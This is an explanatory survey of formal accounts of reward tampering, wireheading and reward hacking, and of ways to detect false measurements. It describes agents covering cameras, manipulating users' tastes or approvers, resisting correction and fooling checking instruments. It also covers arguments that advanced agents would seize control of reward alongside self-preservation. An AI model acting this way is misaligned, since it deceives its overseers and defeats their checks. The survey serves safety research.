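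Suppose a viewer at first likes 40% of videos of every kind and clicks on the ones she likes. A recommender shows her mostly celebrity gossip until she likes 80% of gossip videos, then shows her nothing else. The reference is a varied feed, which would have left her tastes unchanged. After her tastes have shifted, the recommender gets twice as many clicks as it would have with the varied feed.

If φ records whether she likes each video when she watches it, the outcome has improved, so the recommender has not tampered. If φ records whether she would have liked it with her original tastes, the figure is still 40%, so the recommender has tampered. Including her tastes in φ as an outcome, in order to protect them, would make the shift itself a change in the outcome, and it would no longer count as tampering. The definition can detect the shift only if φ rates the videos by some fixed version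 of her tastes.

Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". If so, they write, these algorithms already tamper with their reward, assuming that the intended task is to serve useful content. The assumption is needed because φ would be different if the task were to get people to press the "like" button.

Her original tastes are not a satisfactory standard either. Suppose she becomes interested in politics on her own and the recommender starts showing her more political videos. Judged by her original tastes, the videos are no better than before, but she clicks on more of them, so a system that merely kept up with her would count as tampering. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) identifies the same problem with a proposed remedy: modeling users' preferences at the start and rewarding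 the system for the engagement the model predicts. The outdated model would serve users poorly if their interests had changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) more broadly criticizes alignment methods that aim at a fixed set of values or at a user's currently inferred preferences, because neither target accounts for how people and societies change.

A better standard is the tastes she would have had under the reference action. Her interest in politics would have developed anyway, so following it improves the outcome, but her enthusiasm for gossip would not have developed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* proposes a similar comparison, in which designers could treat the way users would change without the system's interference as safe. Its model, trained on records of past behaviour, predicts how users would change under different recommenders and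 worked well in simulated experiments. Real users are more difficult because, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out, it is hard to tell whether a recommender has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit it.

Even a perfect prediction of people's undisturbed tastes would not show whether those tastes are the right ones to use. *Solutions to preference manipulation* argues in its title for knowing people's meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. These are hard to infer from behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that the signals recommenders use correlate poorly with what people want to want, since someone may watch a video only because it is eye-catching. Some changes in users are also intended. *Explicit User Manipulation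 in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) cites work on using a recommender to make its users less polarised. If that is the task, the users' changed attitudes are the outcome, and φ should record them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems inevitably help form what people want, so researchers should measure and govern this influence instead of matching systems to people's current preferences. If so, a test for tampering is of limited use here. It can show that a recommender gained clicks without serving the tastes someone chose as the standard, but it can't determine which changes in taste are good for people.

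φ has to cover the same period as R, as with the robot's doormat. For the recommender, both must extend to the time when the shift in tastes increases reward. But φ shouldn't extend much beyond the last reward in the comparison. If the household robot's designer discovers the covered lens a month later and replaces the robot with a better one, the floors will be cleaner from then on. A φ that included those floors would change, and covering the lens would no longer count as tampering, simply because somebody had discovered it.

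The table gives the verdicts in all these cases. It leaves out the full world state, under which none of the actions is tampering.

| Action | Reference action | φ is the intended reward | φ is the intended features | φ is the smallest statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the lens | Idle | tampering | tampering | tampering |
| Wash dishes and cover the floor camera | Clean the floor | tampering | not tampering | tampering |
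| Circle the lagoon | Stay at the start | tampering | not tampering | not tampering |
| Set barometers to read high | Do nothing | tampering | tampering | tampering |
| Build small domes | Do nothing | tampering | tampering only if φ ignores tiny differences | tampering only if φ ignores tiny differences |
| Fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Do nothing | tampering if people enjoy the weather exactly as before | not tampering | not tampering |
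| Switch off the proof check | Submit the same proof with the check on | tampering | tampering | tampering |
| Copy leaked answers | Submit a wrong answer | tampering if copied answers deserve no credit | not tampering | not tampering |
| Shift a viewer's tastes | Show a varied feed | tampering if her unshifted tastes are the standard | not tampering | not tampering |

More cases in the table count as tampering with the intended reward as the task-relevant statistic than with any other, partly because every reference action achieves as little of the intended goal as the suspected action. If the reference action were finishing the boat race, circling the lagoon would not count as tampering in any column.

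### Labels and frames of reference

Causal models of tampering label some variables as part of the reward process and others as part of the ordinary world. One reader of Everitt and colleagues' paper objected that the real world has no such labels. Actions that affect an agent's goals are a messy subset of actions that affect the world, but the model separates them neatly in advance.

Tom Everitt replied that the agent in the model chooses from the available actions, which change the environment and somehow lead to reward. The labels are for the analyst, to distinguish the effects designers want the agent to use from those they don't. Everitt added that one of the paper's remedies, current-RF optimization, doesn't depend on the labels. In this design, the agent predicts future states of the world and scores them with its current reward function. It only needs to be able to run that function,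 and replacing the function later wouldn't raise the score.

This is a good defence of the remedy, but it doesn't help a definition of tampering as much. Even if designers can build an agent that avoids tampering without labelling its environment, an observer needs φ, which is a label, to tell whether an agent has tampered. Everitt and colleagues accept this for their own definition. They write that an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't contain enough information to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone has to interpret part of the environment as the reward function and state the conditions under which it should work.

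Another critic asked who decides how to divide the world into variables. People mostly do it in similar ways, but an AI system might not. Everitt answered that the variables form a frame of reference. Each variable comes with procedures for measuring and setting it, and once people have agreed on these, anyone who runs the same experiment will find the same distribution of results. In that sense, causal relations are objective even though the choice of variables is not.

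The critic responded with the example of a lawn that needs water only when a violet cube is on it. A sensor turns on the sprinklers when it detects violet. The owner puts out a cube, comes back a week later and finds the grass dead, because the paint was a fine mixture of red and blue that looked violet to a person but not to the sensor. Everitt said that the owner and the sensor were using different measuring procedures and therefore different variables. He agreed that causal models don't solve the general problem of making words refer to the right things, and said that ordinary language has the same problem.

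To specify φ, the designer has to choose a measuring procedure as well as a feature such as the floor, and keep that procedure out of the robot's reach. "Looks clean from the doorway" and "has less than a gram of dust per square metre" are different statistics. Suppose a robot sweeps the dirt under the carpet, and the camera rewards the robot because the floor looks clean, but the amount of dust in the room stays the same. The robot has earned the reward under the first statistic but tampered under the second.

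### Whether φ only moves the problem

One possible objection is that φ only moves the problem of specifying the task from the reward function to the statistic. This is true for the lagoon, the leaked answers and the viewer's tastes, where whoever chooses φ is deciding what the task was, and the calculation that follows adds little. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, since their designs remove incentives to tamper but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

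Still, a designer can often specify φ even when they can't specify a good reward function. A reward function has to weigh every outcome against every other, such as a clean floor against clean dishes, and a small mistake in the weights can change what the agent learns to do. A φ that lists intended features needs no weights, so the designer who mistakenly set the reward for clean dishes to 0.8 could still use the list to detect a covered camera.

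People who disagree about what an AI was for can still agree that it tampered, without settling on a single φ. If an action tampers under a detailed statistic, it also tampers under every statistic that can be computed from it. For the weather AI, let the detailed statistic be the temperature, pressure and composition of the air everywhere outside the barometers. Setting the barometers to read high changes none of this enough to matter, so it is tampering under that statistic. It is therefore also tampering under average pressure, and under people's enjoyment of the weather if that depends only on the air around them.

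They can't settle the carbon dioxide case this way. The gas changes the detailed statistic and the average pressure, but may not change people's enjoyment of the weather. Whether the AI tampered then depends on whether its task was to raise the pressure or to improve the weather, which its designers would have to specify.

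## How other formal accounts classify the same acts

Other formal accounts of tampering also require someone to specify part of the task, though not always as a statistic φ. Some use a true utility function, some a list of conditions the agent mustn't break, and some a boundary between the world and the agent's instruments. Four acts show how the accounts differ: covering the lens, circling the lagoon, repairing a stuck camera, and tidying a little while covering the lens. If φ records the floor and the reference action is idling, the causal definition's two conditions wrongly flag the repair as tampering and miss the case where the robot tidies while covering the lens.

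### Inner reward and self-delusion

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge who observes the state s and issues an inner reward u*(s), where u* is the true utility function. The agent receives

r = d_s(u*(s)).

The function d_s, called self-delusion, is part of the state. Normally it passes the inner reward on unchanged. If a chess-playing agent rewires its sensor to report a win after every game, d_s turns every inner reward into 1. In the terms used so far, u*(s) is the intended reward and r is the received reward.

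The agent has to learn u* from the rewards it receives, and it holds two kinds of belief. B(r | s) is the probability it gives to receiving reward r in state s, while C(r | s) is the probability it gives to s really being worth r. Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if, in every state that might result,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r.

Suppose the household robot has a camera that makes no errors. The robot is 90% sure that a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty floor 0, and it gives the reverse a 10% chance. When the floor is dirty and the lens is covered, the robot is certain of a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the floor is worth 1. These probabilities differ, so the constraint rules out covering the lens. It also rules out tidying the floor and covering the lens together, because it compares beliefs within each state and doesn't require the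 floors to stay the same. C has the same role as the intended reading rule k*, but it belongs to the agent, not the designer.

Without the constraint, an agent could profit by manufacturing evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a chess agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to its being worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will take the reward as proof that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1. Under the constraint, the value of any permitted action reduces to

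V(a) = Σ_(s,u) B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where C(u) is the agent's present belief in each utility function. The received reward has dropped out of the formula, and losing is worth −1/3.

The constraint can still permit a delusion. Suppose the agent thinks a loss is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and it rewires its sensor to swap the two. It expects each reward half the time with or without the swap, so B still equals C. If the judge actually dislikes losses, a lost game now earns 1 instead of −1. The swap changes the reward but not the result on the board, so it is tampering under the two conditions, which use the actual probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs. Everitt and Hutter list such a swap as permitted in the example with two-to-one odds, but by their definition those odds would exclude it after a loss. In their simulation, the agent's unequal odds usually did exclude it. They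 also note that the agent has nothing to gain from a delusion that the constraint permits.

Repairing a stuck camera is allowed because it makes B and C agree again. The robot may not idle while the camera is stuck, because it would then expect a reward on only 10% of clean floors. The lagoon case can't arise in this model, since the judge's inner reward always equals the true utility. The model also can't represent a camera's ordinary errors except as delusions.

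### Changing the reward function or its input

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues replace the perfect judge with a reward program that may be wrong. They distinguish interference with the program from interference with the information it reads. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the program by breaking one of the conditions under which the designers expect the program to match their intentions. It tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship between the task-relevant features and the program's observations outside that relationship's "intended range of variation".

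Their gridworld with the faulty reward function contains rocks, a diamond and a goal area. At each step, the agent receives

R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers intend θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1, but the values start reversed. Visiting the user corrects both, and the agent can also flip either value by stepping on a tile. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both values to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

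Let φ record which objects are in the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, the reward per step is 0 under the starting values and 2 after the agent has flipped θ_diamond. Flipping is tampering under the two conditions when compared with moving the same objects without touching the tile, because the reward changes and φ doesn't. It isn't tampering when compared with standing still, because moving the objects changes φ. Everitt and colleagues don't need the comparison, since the designers' conditions forbid stepping on the tile.

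The accounts disagree about visiting the user. If only a diamond is in the goal area, the visit raises the reward per step from −1 to 1 without moving anything. The two conditions count the visit as tampering relative to staying away, whereas Everitt and colleagues count staying away as tampering.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a similar world in which the agent and the reward program see only four tiles at a time. Visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, where it stays as the agent moves. The agent earns the most by adding four fakes and walking to the goal area. A fifth visit removes all the fakes. If φ records the real diamonds, adding the fakes meets both conditions compared with the same walk without them. If the agent also pushes the real diamond into the goal area, its behavior no longer meets both conditions compared with standing still, but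 the observations are just as far outside their intended range. The fifth visit brings the observations back within range, so Everitt and colleagues wouldn't count it as tampering, although it meets both conditions, as other repairs do.

The intended range is more flexible than k*, which is a single rule. A designer could replace k* with a set of acceptable rules, one for each direction a robot may point its camera, and count an action as tampering only if the actual rule falls outside the set. Someone would still have to choose the set. Circling the lagoon would not count as tampering under either standard, because the boat changes neither the scoring program nor what it reads.

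The two kinds of tampering also differ in how easily an engineer can check for them. An engineer can run the reward program on any input, but checking a camera requires arranging real floors in front of it. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a kind of gaming because the program still works as written, but input tampering isn't gaming under a definition that requires the whole reward process to stay intact.

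### A boundary around the state

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses a causal graph that separates the state of the environment from the agent's own parts, namely the reward signal, the reward function, the observation and the function that produces it. A fuller version adds the agent's beliefs and its rule for updating them. A dualistic agent can directly affect only the state, while a partially embedded agent can also affect at least one of its own parts.

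Let Π_D(q) be the set of policies for the dualistic agent in environment q, and Π_P(q) the set for the partially embedded one. An embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)

in every environment where each set leaves out some possible policy. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never have a policy in common. Informally, the definition asks whether an agent would behave differently if its own parts were out of reach.

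The household robot does best by cleaning if the lens is out of reach, and by covering the lens if it isn't. Comparing these two situations detects the problem even though the floors differ, so it handles the case where the two conditions fail with cleaning as the reference. But the comparison classifies agents, not individual acts. Majha and colleagues add that an agent wireheads whenever it acts on anything other than the state, which includes a robot that both tidies and covers its lens.

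That addition also makes a repair count as wireheading, and Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may include desirable repairs, such as an agent improving the function that produces its observations. They find it harder to imagine an agent correcting its own faulty reward function, since it would have no incentive to do so without a person involved. They treat the lagoon example as specification gaming, and conjecture that gaming and wireheading are the only ways an agent's goals can differ from its designer's. They also concede that it is hard to decide where the state ends and the observation begins.

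Africa and Ting express a similar boundary as an equation. In their model, an action a leads to a hidden state s′, and the agent then receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). A function R̃ turns the observation into a reward. An action is task-focused if

O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′),

so that it influences the observation only by changing the state. Wireheading means choosing some other action to exploit the observation process, and Africa and Ting prove that such an action wins whenever it is always available and always earns the maximum.

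Their equation implies the fixed-rule assumption, with the full hidden state as φ. To find the probability of a reward r, add up the probabilities of all the observations that R̃ turns into r:

P(r | do(a), s′) = Σ_(o: R̃(o)=r) O(o | s′, a) = Σ_(o: R̃(o)=r) O(o | s′) = k(r | s′).

k no longer depends on which task-focused action is taken, so, as under any fixed rule, none of these actions can be tampering relative to another. But an action can also leave k unchanged without being task-focused. For example, a robot that tints the camera's picture in a way that doesn't affect the reward program's output violates Africa and Ting's equation but doesn't change k.

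Using the full hidden state as φ causes the same problem that full world states cause elsewhere. If s′ includes the picture on the lens, the reading depends only on s′, so covering the lens counts as task-focused. The modeller can avoid this by leaving the lens out of the state, but only if the picture comes down at the end of the day. A picture that stays up affects tomorrow's reading, so tomorrow's state must include it, and hanging it counts as task-focused again.

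In their model of a language model that grades its own answers, the state consists of the prompt and the history, and the observation is the grade. If the state also included the answer, honest grades would follow a fixed rule, under which each answer gets the grade it deserves. Automatic top grades would also follow a fixed rule, under which every answer gets 1. The equation can't determine which rule should count as O(o | s′), so the designer still has to supply the equivalent of k*.

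### What an agent gains by controlling something

Causal influence diagrams are causal graphs for decision problems. A square node stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the utility it maximizes, and a circle for any other variable. Ordinary arrows show causal influence, while dotted arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. For the household robot, the action is the decision, the received reward is the utility, and the floor and the lens are circles between them.

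In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to find which variables an agent could have an instrumental control incentive for, as the robot does for its lens. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows this incentive for a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The robot's diagram therefore allows an incentive for the floor as well as the lens, and only the probabilities show that the robot has none for the floor.

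An agent can have an incentive to control something without tampering. For example, a robot whose lens is out of reach has an incentive to control the floor, as the designer wanted. Incentives also concern only effects that the agent can use. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that its users' original preferences would predict. No causal path then runs from the users' changed opinions to the reward, but the posts may still polarise people as a side effect. The two conditions wouldn't count this as tampering either, since the change in opinions no longer affects the reward.

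An incentive can also depend on how the agent expects to act later. Under current-RF optimization, an agent scores predicted futures with its current reward function. If it takes into account how a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it has an incentive to prevent the correction. In the world of rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. A variant that plans as if its current function would control all its later actions lacks this incentive and ends up gathering diamonds.

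*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path criterion to training on longer tasks. The method trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the action with later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over the current and all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the current state, reward and approval.

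The MONA paper tests its method in a gridworld where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view with a box, which let it push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this.

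Whether blocking the camera is tampering under the two conditions depends on φ. Compared with pushing in one box, it is tampering if φ records only whether the hole contains a box, but the reward counts as earned if φ counts boxes. In both cases the program gives the correct reward for each box, but the agent has disabled the mechanism that ends the episode.

The household robot example shows the difference between an incentive and an act. Covering the lens just after the daily reading raises reward only on later days, so a robot trained with MONA one day at a time would have no incentive to do it. But if the robot knocked the picture over the lens by accident, the act would meet both conditions over the week. Covering the lens before the reading raises reward on the same day, so MONA doesn't protect against it.

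Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits: the method can't fix undesired single actions that earn a high reward, and removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour never occurs. The agent also keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The proof requires that approval not depend on the action's actual consequences. In a loan-review task, they dropped this requirement and based approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the agent's summary. The agent learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, although it was supposed to leave nationality out.

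### Comparing two reward functions

Hackability is a relation between two reward functions, so it isn't a property of an action or an agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J_1(π) and J_2(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under each function. The functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

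J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

In other words, the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it never ranks one room above two. If the rooms are instead truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable, but raising the kitchen's true value to 3 makes it hackable.

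For the robot with the camera, the two functions are received reward and intended reward. Covering the lens earns more received reward than cleaning but less intended reward, so the functions are hackable. But covering and idling earn the same intended reward, so they don't form a reversed pair. More generally, if φ determines the intended reward, the unchanged-outcome condition makes the expected intended reward equal under both actions, while a reversal requires it to differ. A pair of actions that meets the two tampering conditions therefore can't also show that the functions are hackable.

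Hackability shows that the robot does worse by covering than by cleaning, which the two conditions miss. But it doesn't distinguish covering from circling the lagoon instead of racing, since both raise one reward and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of hacking. They call the boundary between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could forbid every kind of tampering if the state recorded its effects.

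The stuck camera example shows that hackability reveals little about a single act. While the camera is stuck, every policy earns 0.10, so the reward is constant and can't reverse any ranking. Once the robot can repair the camera, repairing it and then idling earns 0.27, while cleaning without a repair still earns 0.10. The intended reward ranks cleaning without a repair higher, so the two reward functions are now hackable because a harmless action became available. Hackability is also a very easy condition to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every policy, including random ones, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

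### Influencing which reward function the agent learns

An agent may also be able to influence which goal it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues describe a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor goal gives 1.

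If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function the agent learns is the same under every policy. This holds if each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability, since the child then has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks. The parents would still sometimes disagree, however, and the choice of parent would then determine the goal.

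A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the probabilities of the reward functions and the agent's history h only provides evidence about which environment μ it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

In this formula, R stands for a whole reward function. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, as in the example with independent answers.

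*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how to translate between this model and the one Everitt and colleagues use. Armstrong divides observations into data, which inform the agent about the reward function, and states, which the function scores. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey guessed that a process is uninfluenceable if the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggable if the decision has no effect on average. The comment calls the second property "riggability", but a process with zero average effect would be unriggable. If Carey's guess is right, the distinction is similar to the difference between requiring the same task outcome in every case and requiring only the same distribution of outcomes.

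In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because the reward function still favours white half the time on average, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose.

Suppose there are no draws, and the agent wins half its games when it tries and can always lose. Reversing the reward and losing earns 1 per game, while trying to win earns 0.5 on average. The reversal meets the two conditions for tampering when compared with losing without it, because the result is the same and the reward rises from 0 to 1. It doesn't meet them when compared with trying to win, because the results differ.

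These properties don't detect a covered lens. If the robot's reward function is fixed and takes camera readings as input, a false reading changes the reward but not the function. The properties apply more naturally to the faulty reward function in the gridworld, where the agent ends up with one function if it visits the user and another if it stays away. The learning process is then riggable, but that label applies equally to both choices, so it doesn't identify staying away as the wrong one.

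### Four acts compared

In the table, the two conditions use doing nothing as the reference action. φ records the floor in the three household cases. The robot in the repair column can repair its camera but can't cover the lens. Each hackability entry names another available policy that forms a reversed pair with the act.

| Account | Cover the lens | Circle the lagoon | Repair a stuck camera | Tidy a little and cover the lens |
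|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two conditions | tampering | depends on φ | tampering | not tampering |
| Constraint on self-delusion | ruled out | can't arise | permitted | ruled out |
| Intended conditions and range of variation | input tampering | gaming | not tampering | input tampering |
| Acting on anything but the state | wireheading | specification gaming | wireheading | wireheading |
| Task-focused actions, camera left out of the state | not task-focused | task-focused | not task-focused | not task-focused |
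| Task-focused actions, camera included in the state | task-focused | task-focused | task-focused | task-focused |
| Control incentive | for the lens | for the targets | for the camera | for the lens, not the floor |
| Hackability | with cleaning | with racing | with cleaning but not repairing | with cleaning |
| Riggability, fixed reward function | not riggable | not riggable | not riggable | not riggable |

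## Measuring the statistic when the agent can reach the instruments

To apply the unchanged-outcome condition to the household robot, someone has to measure how often the floor ends up clean. The robot's own camera can't provide that figure, because the robot may have tampered with it. Suppose the designer adds a second, equally accurate camera and uses it only for checking. If the robot hangs a picture over both lenses, the reward rises from 0.27 to 1, and so does the measured rate of clean floors, which makes the robot look like an excellent cleaner. Any further camera added as a check would have the same weakness.

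Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an online article about AI alignment, traces this kind of problem to goals that depend on sensor input. In its example, the designers want an agent to earn its reward only by putting a real apricot on a plate, but a capable enough agent can produce the same sensor reading in other ways. The problem remains if a person replaces the sensor. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an agent has an incentive to influence a person's feedback if it learns its reward function from that feedback while also maximizing the function.

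Ordinary measurement error is much less serious. If the checking camera stays uncovered, it reads "clean" with probability m = 0.10 + 0.85p, where p is the true chance of a clean floor. The designer can solve this for p, so two actions with the same measured rate also have the same true rate. The measurement becomes misleading when an action changes how the camera's readings depend on the floor. The checking camera therefore needs its own fixed-rule assumption. It can be inaccurate, as long as the robot can affect its readings only by changing the floor.

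### Where the regress stops

One instrument that the robot can't reach is enough to end the regress. In the causal graph, every directed path from the action to this instrument must pass through the task outcome. We have to establish this from knowledge of how the instrument works and what the robot can do, because the readings can't establish it. For example, we might know that the camera hangs behind a window the robot can't open.

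Engineers who protect electronic hardware face the same regress. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) distinguishes between making access difficult, monitoring for intrusions with sensors, and using seals that leave traces for later inspection. It recommends placing the detection mechanism inside the protected area so that the mechanism can resist attacks. An intruder then has to get past the detector to disable it.

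A later audit can also work. If the designer switches the robot off each evening and inspects the floor, the robot can't interfere during the inspection, though it may have swept dirt under the carpet beforehand. The audit therefore has to examine something the robot couldn't have faked earlier. If the designer inspects only on some days, choosing them at random after the robot has finished work prevents it from behaving differently on those days.

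Another option is to test the instrument with inputs the agent can't predict. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) develops such a test for radiation detectors used in nuclear inspections, which someone might alter to hide a treaty violation. Inspectors run a detector at random combinations of settings and record its output as a signature. They can use the signature to check another detector of the same type, although differences in manufacturing and wear can look like tampering. The household robot's designer could similarly show the robot's camera clean and dirty test floors at random times, and a covered camera would register every dirty floor as clean.

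In a simulation, researchers can log the true state directly. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* reports that a standard agent in the world of rocks and diamonds collected more reward than one that used current-RF optimization, but was much worse at collecting diamonds. A simulation shows how an agent would behave in a real house only if the house offers similar opportunities to tamper and the agent responds to them in the same way.

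### What an agent can learn from its rewards

Nobody would need to specify φ if the agent could infer it from its rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that rewards leave a basic ambiguity. If designers send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may be that the reward was sent, and no observation can refute this, because the agent never observes a reward that wasn't sent.

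Suppose the household robot considers two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the real floor or that it depends on what the camera records. Both predict the same rewards while the lens is uncovered. If the robot starts out 100 times as confident in the floor hypothesis, the odds will still be 100 to 1 after a thousand days of cleaning with the lens uncovered.

Now suppose the robot covers the lens on a day when it knows the floor is dirty, and receives a reward of 1. The probability of this was 0.10 under the floor hypothesis, the camera's usual error rate, and 1 under the camera hypothesis, so the odds fall to 10 to 1 in favour of the floor. After two more such days, they are 10 to 1 in favour of the camera. The robot could instead conclude that the designer wants clean floors and that the rewards on covered days were false. Like the robot in the shower, it can't tell from the rewards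 alone which explanation is right.

The further claim that an advanced agent would actually interfere with its reward, and succeed, rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself.
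4. It can cheaply run experiments that distinguish this hypothesis from the intended goal.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The assumption about bias can fail in simple settings. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than "reward comes from a number in a computer's memory". Experiments may also be less worthwhile for a myopic agent, which values only near-term reward, because each one takes up part of that short period. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia and other remedies, including imitating people and inferring goals from human behaviour, but have concerns about all of them.

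Critics also question whether an agent trained on reward would seek reward at all. For example, a monk may believe that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. One reply is that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, and could use the same strategy elsewhere. This shows that the agent must be able to work out where reward comes from, but not that it would pursue reward at the expense of a task it already understands.

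Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept the argument and describe reward tampering combined with self-preservation as the optimal strategy for maximizing reward, if feasible. Michael Cohen co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent support. Also, even if this strategy earns the most reward, training may not produce an agent that finds or follows it.

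Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prove a more encouraging result for reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They divide an answer's features into relevant ones, which should determine the reward, and irrelevant ones, such as length. A model can recover the relevant features from reward data, up to a relabelling, if the irrelevant features vary enough and certain other conditions hold.

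However, the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the relevant features, which amounts to the fixed-rule assumption. If the household robot sometimes covers its lens in the logged data, the state of the lens affects the reward and would count as relevant. The learned φ would then include it, and the definition would no longer count covering the lens as tampering. Reward data can therefore help identify φ only if they come from a period when we know the reward process was intact.

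### Detecting false measurements

An AI system's internal representations might reveal tampering that doesn't show up in the measurements. In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this idea in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They trained language models to predict measurements, including false ones, and tried to use the models' internal representations to tell real successes from fake ones.

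They built four datasets. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the true outcome is failure, which makes the example a fake success. The detector is trained without the true outcomes of untrusted examples. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

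| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond remains after a protector and a robber have acted | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI's company really reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines |
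| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last in a list of conditions | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Its results on 5 to 10 test cases | The baselines did better than the new techniques |

In one fake success from the vault dataset, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already changed how the vault reports shine and contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

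One technique trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. Disagreement can be a sign of tampering, as the household robot example shows. Suppose two cameras make independent errors when uncovered. On days when the robot idles, they disagree 16.3% of the time if it covers neither, 73% if it covers one, and never if it covers both. Perfect agreement is also suspicious, but a robot could avoid it by using pictures that imitate the usual errors.

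This technique did best on the stories, but it scored far below a model trained on the true outcomes, which was nearly perfect. Some classifiers trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing. For the vault dataset, Roger and colleagues state in one passage that no technique came close to a model trained on the true outcomes, and in another that four did. They created the false measurements themselves instead of training an agent to tamper, and their language models had at most 7 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show how well these techniques would work against a capable agent that has learned to avoid them.

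*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses internal representations for a related task, detecting when a model recognises one answer but gives another. The detector scores how strongly the model recognises each option, then subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. A large difference suggests concealment. The researchers calibrate the scores on a copy of the model from before the modification under investigation. As with the trusted examples in the vault dataset, the method depends on data from before the problem began.

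### Swapping the answer

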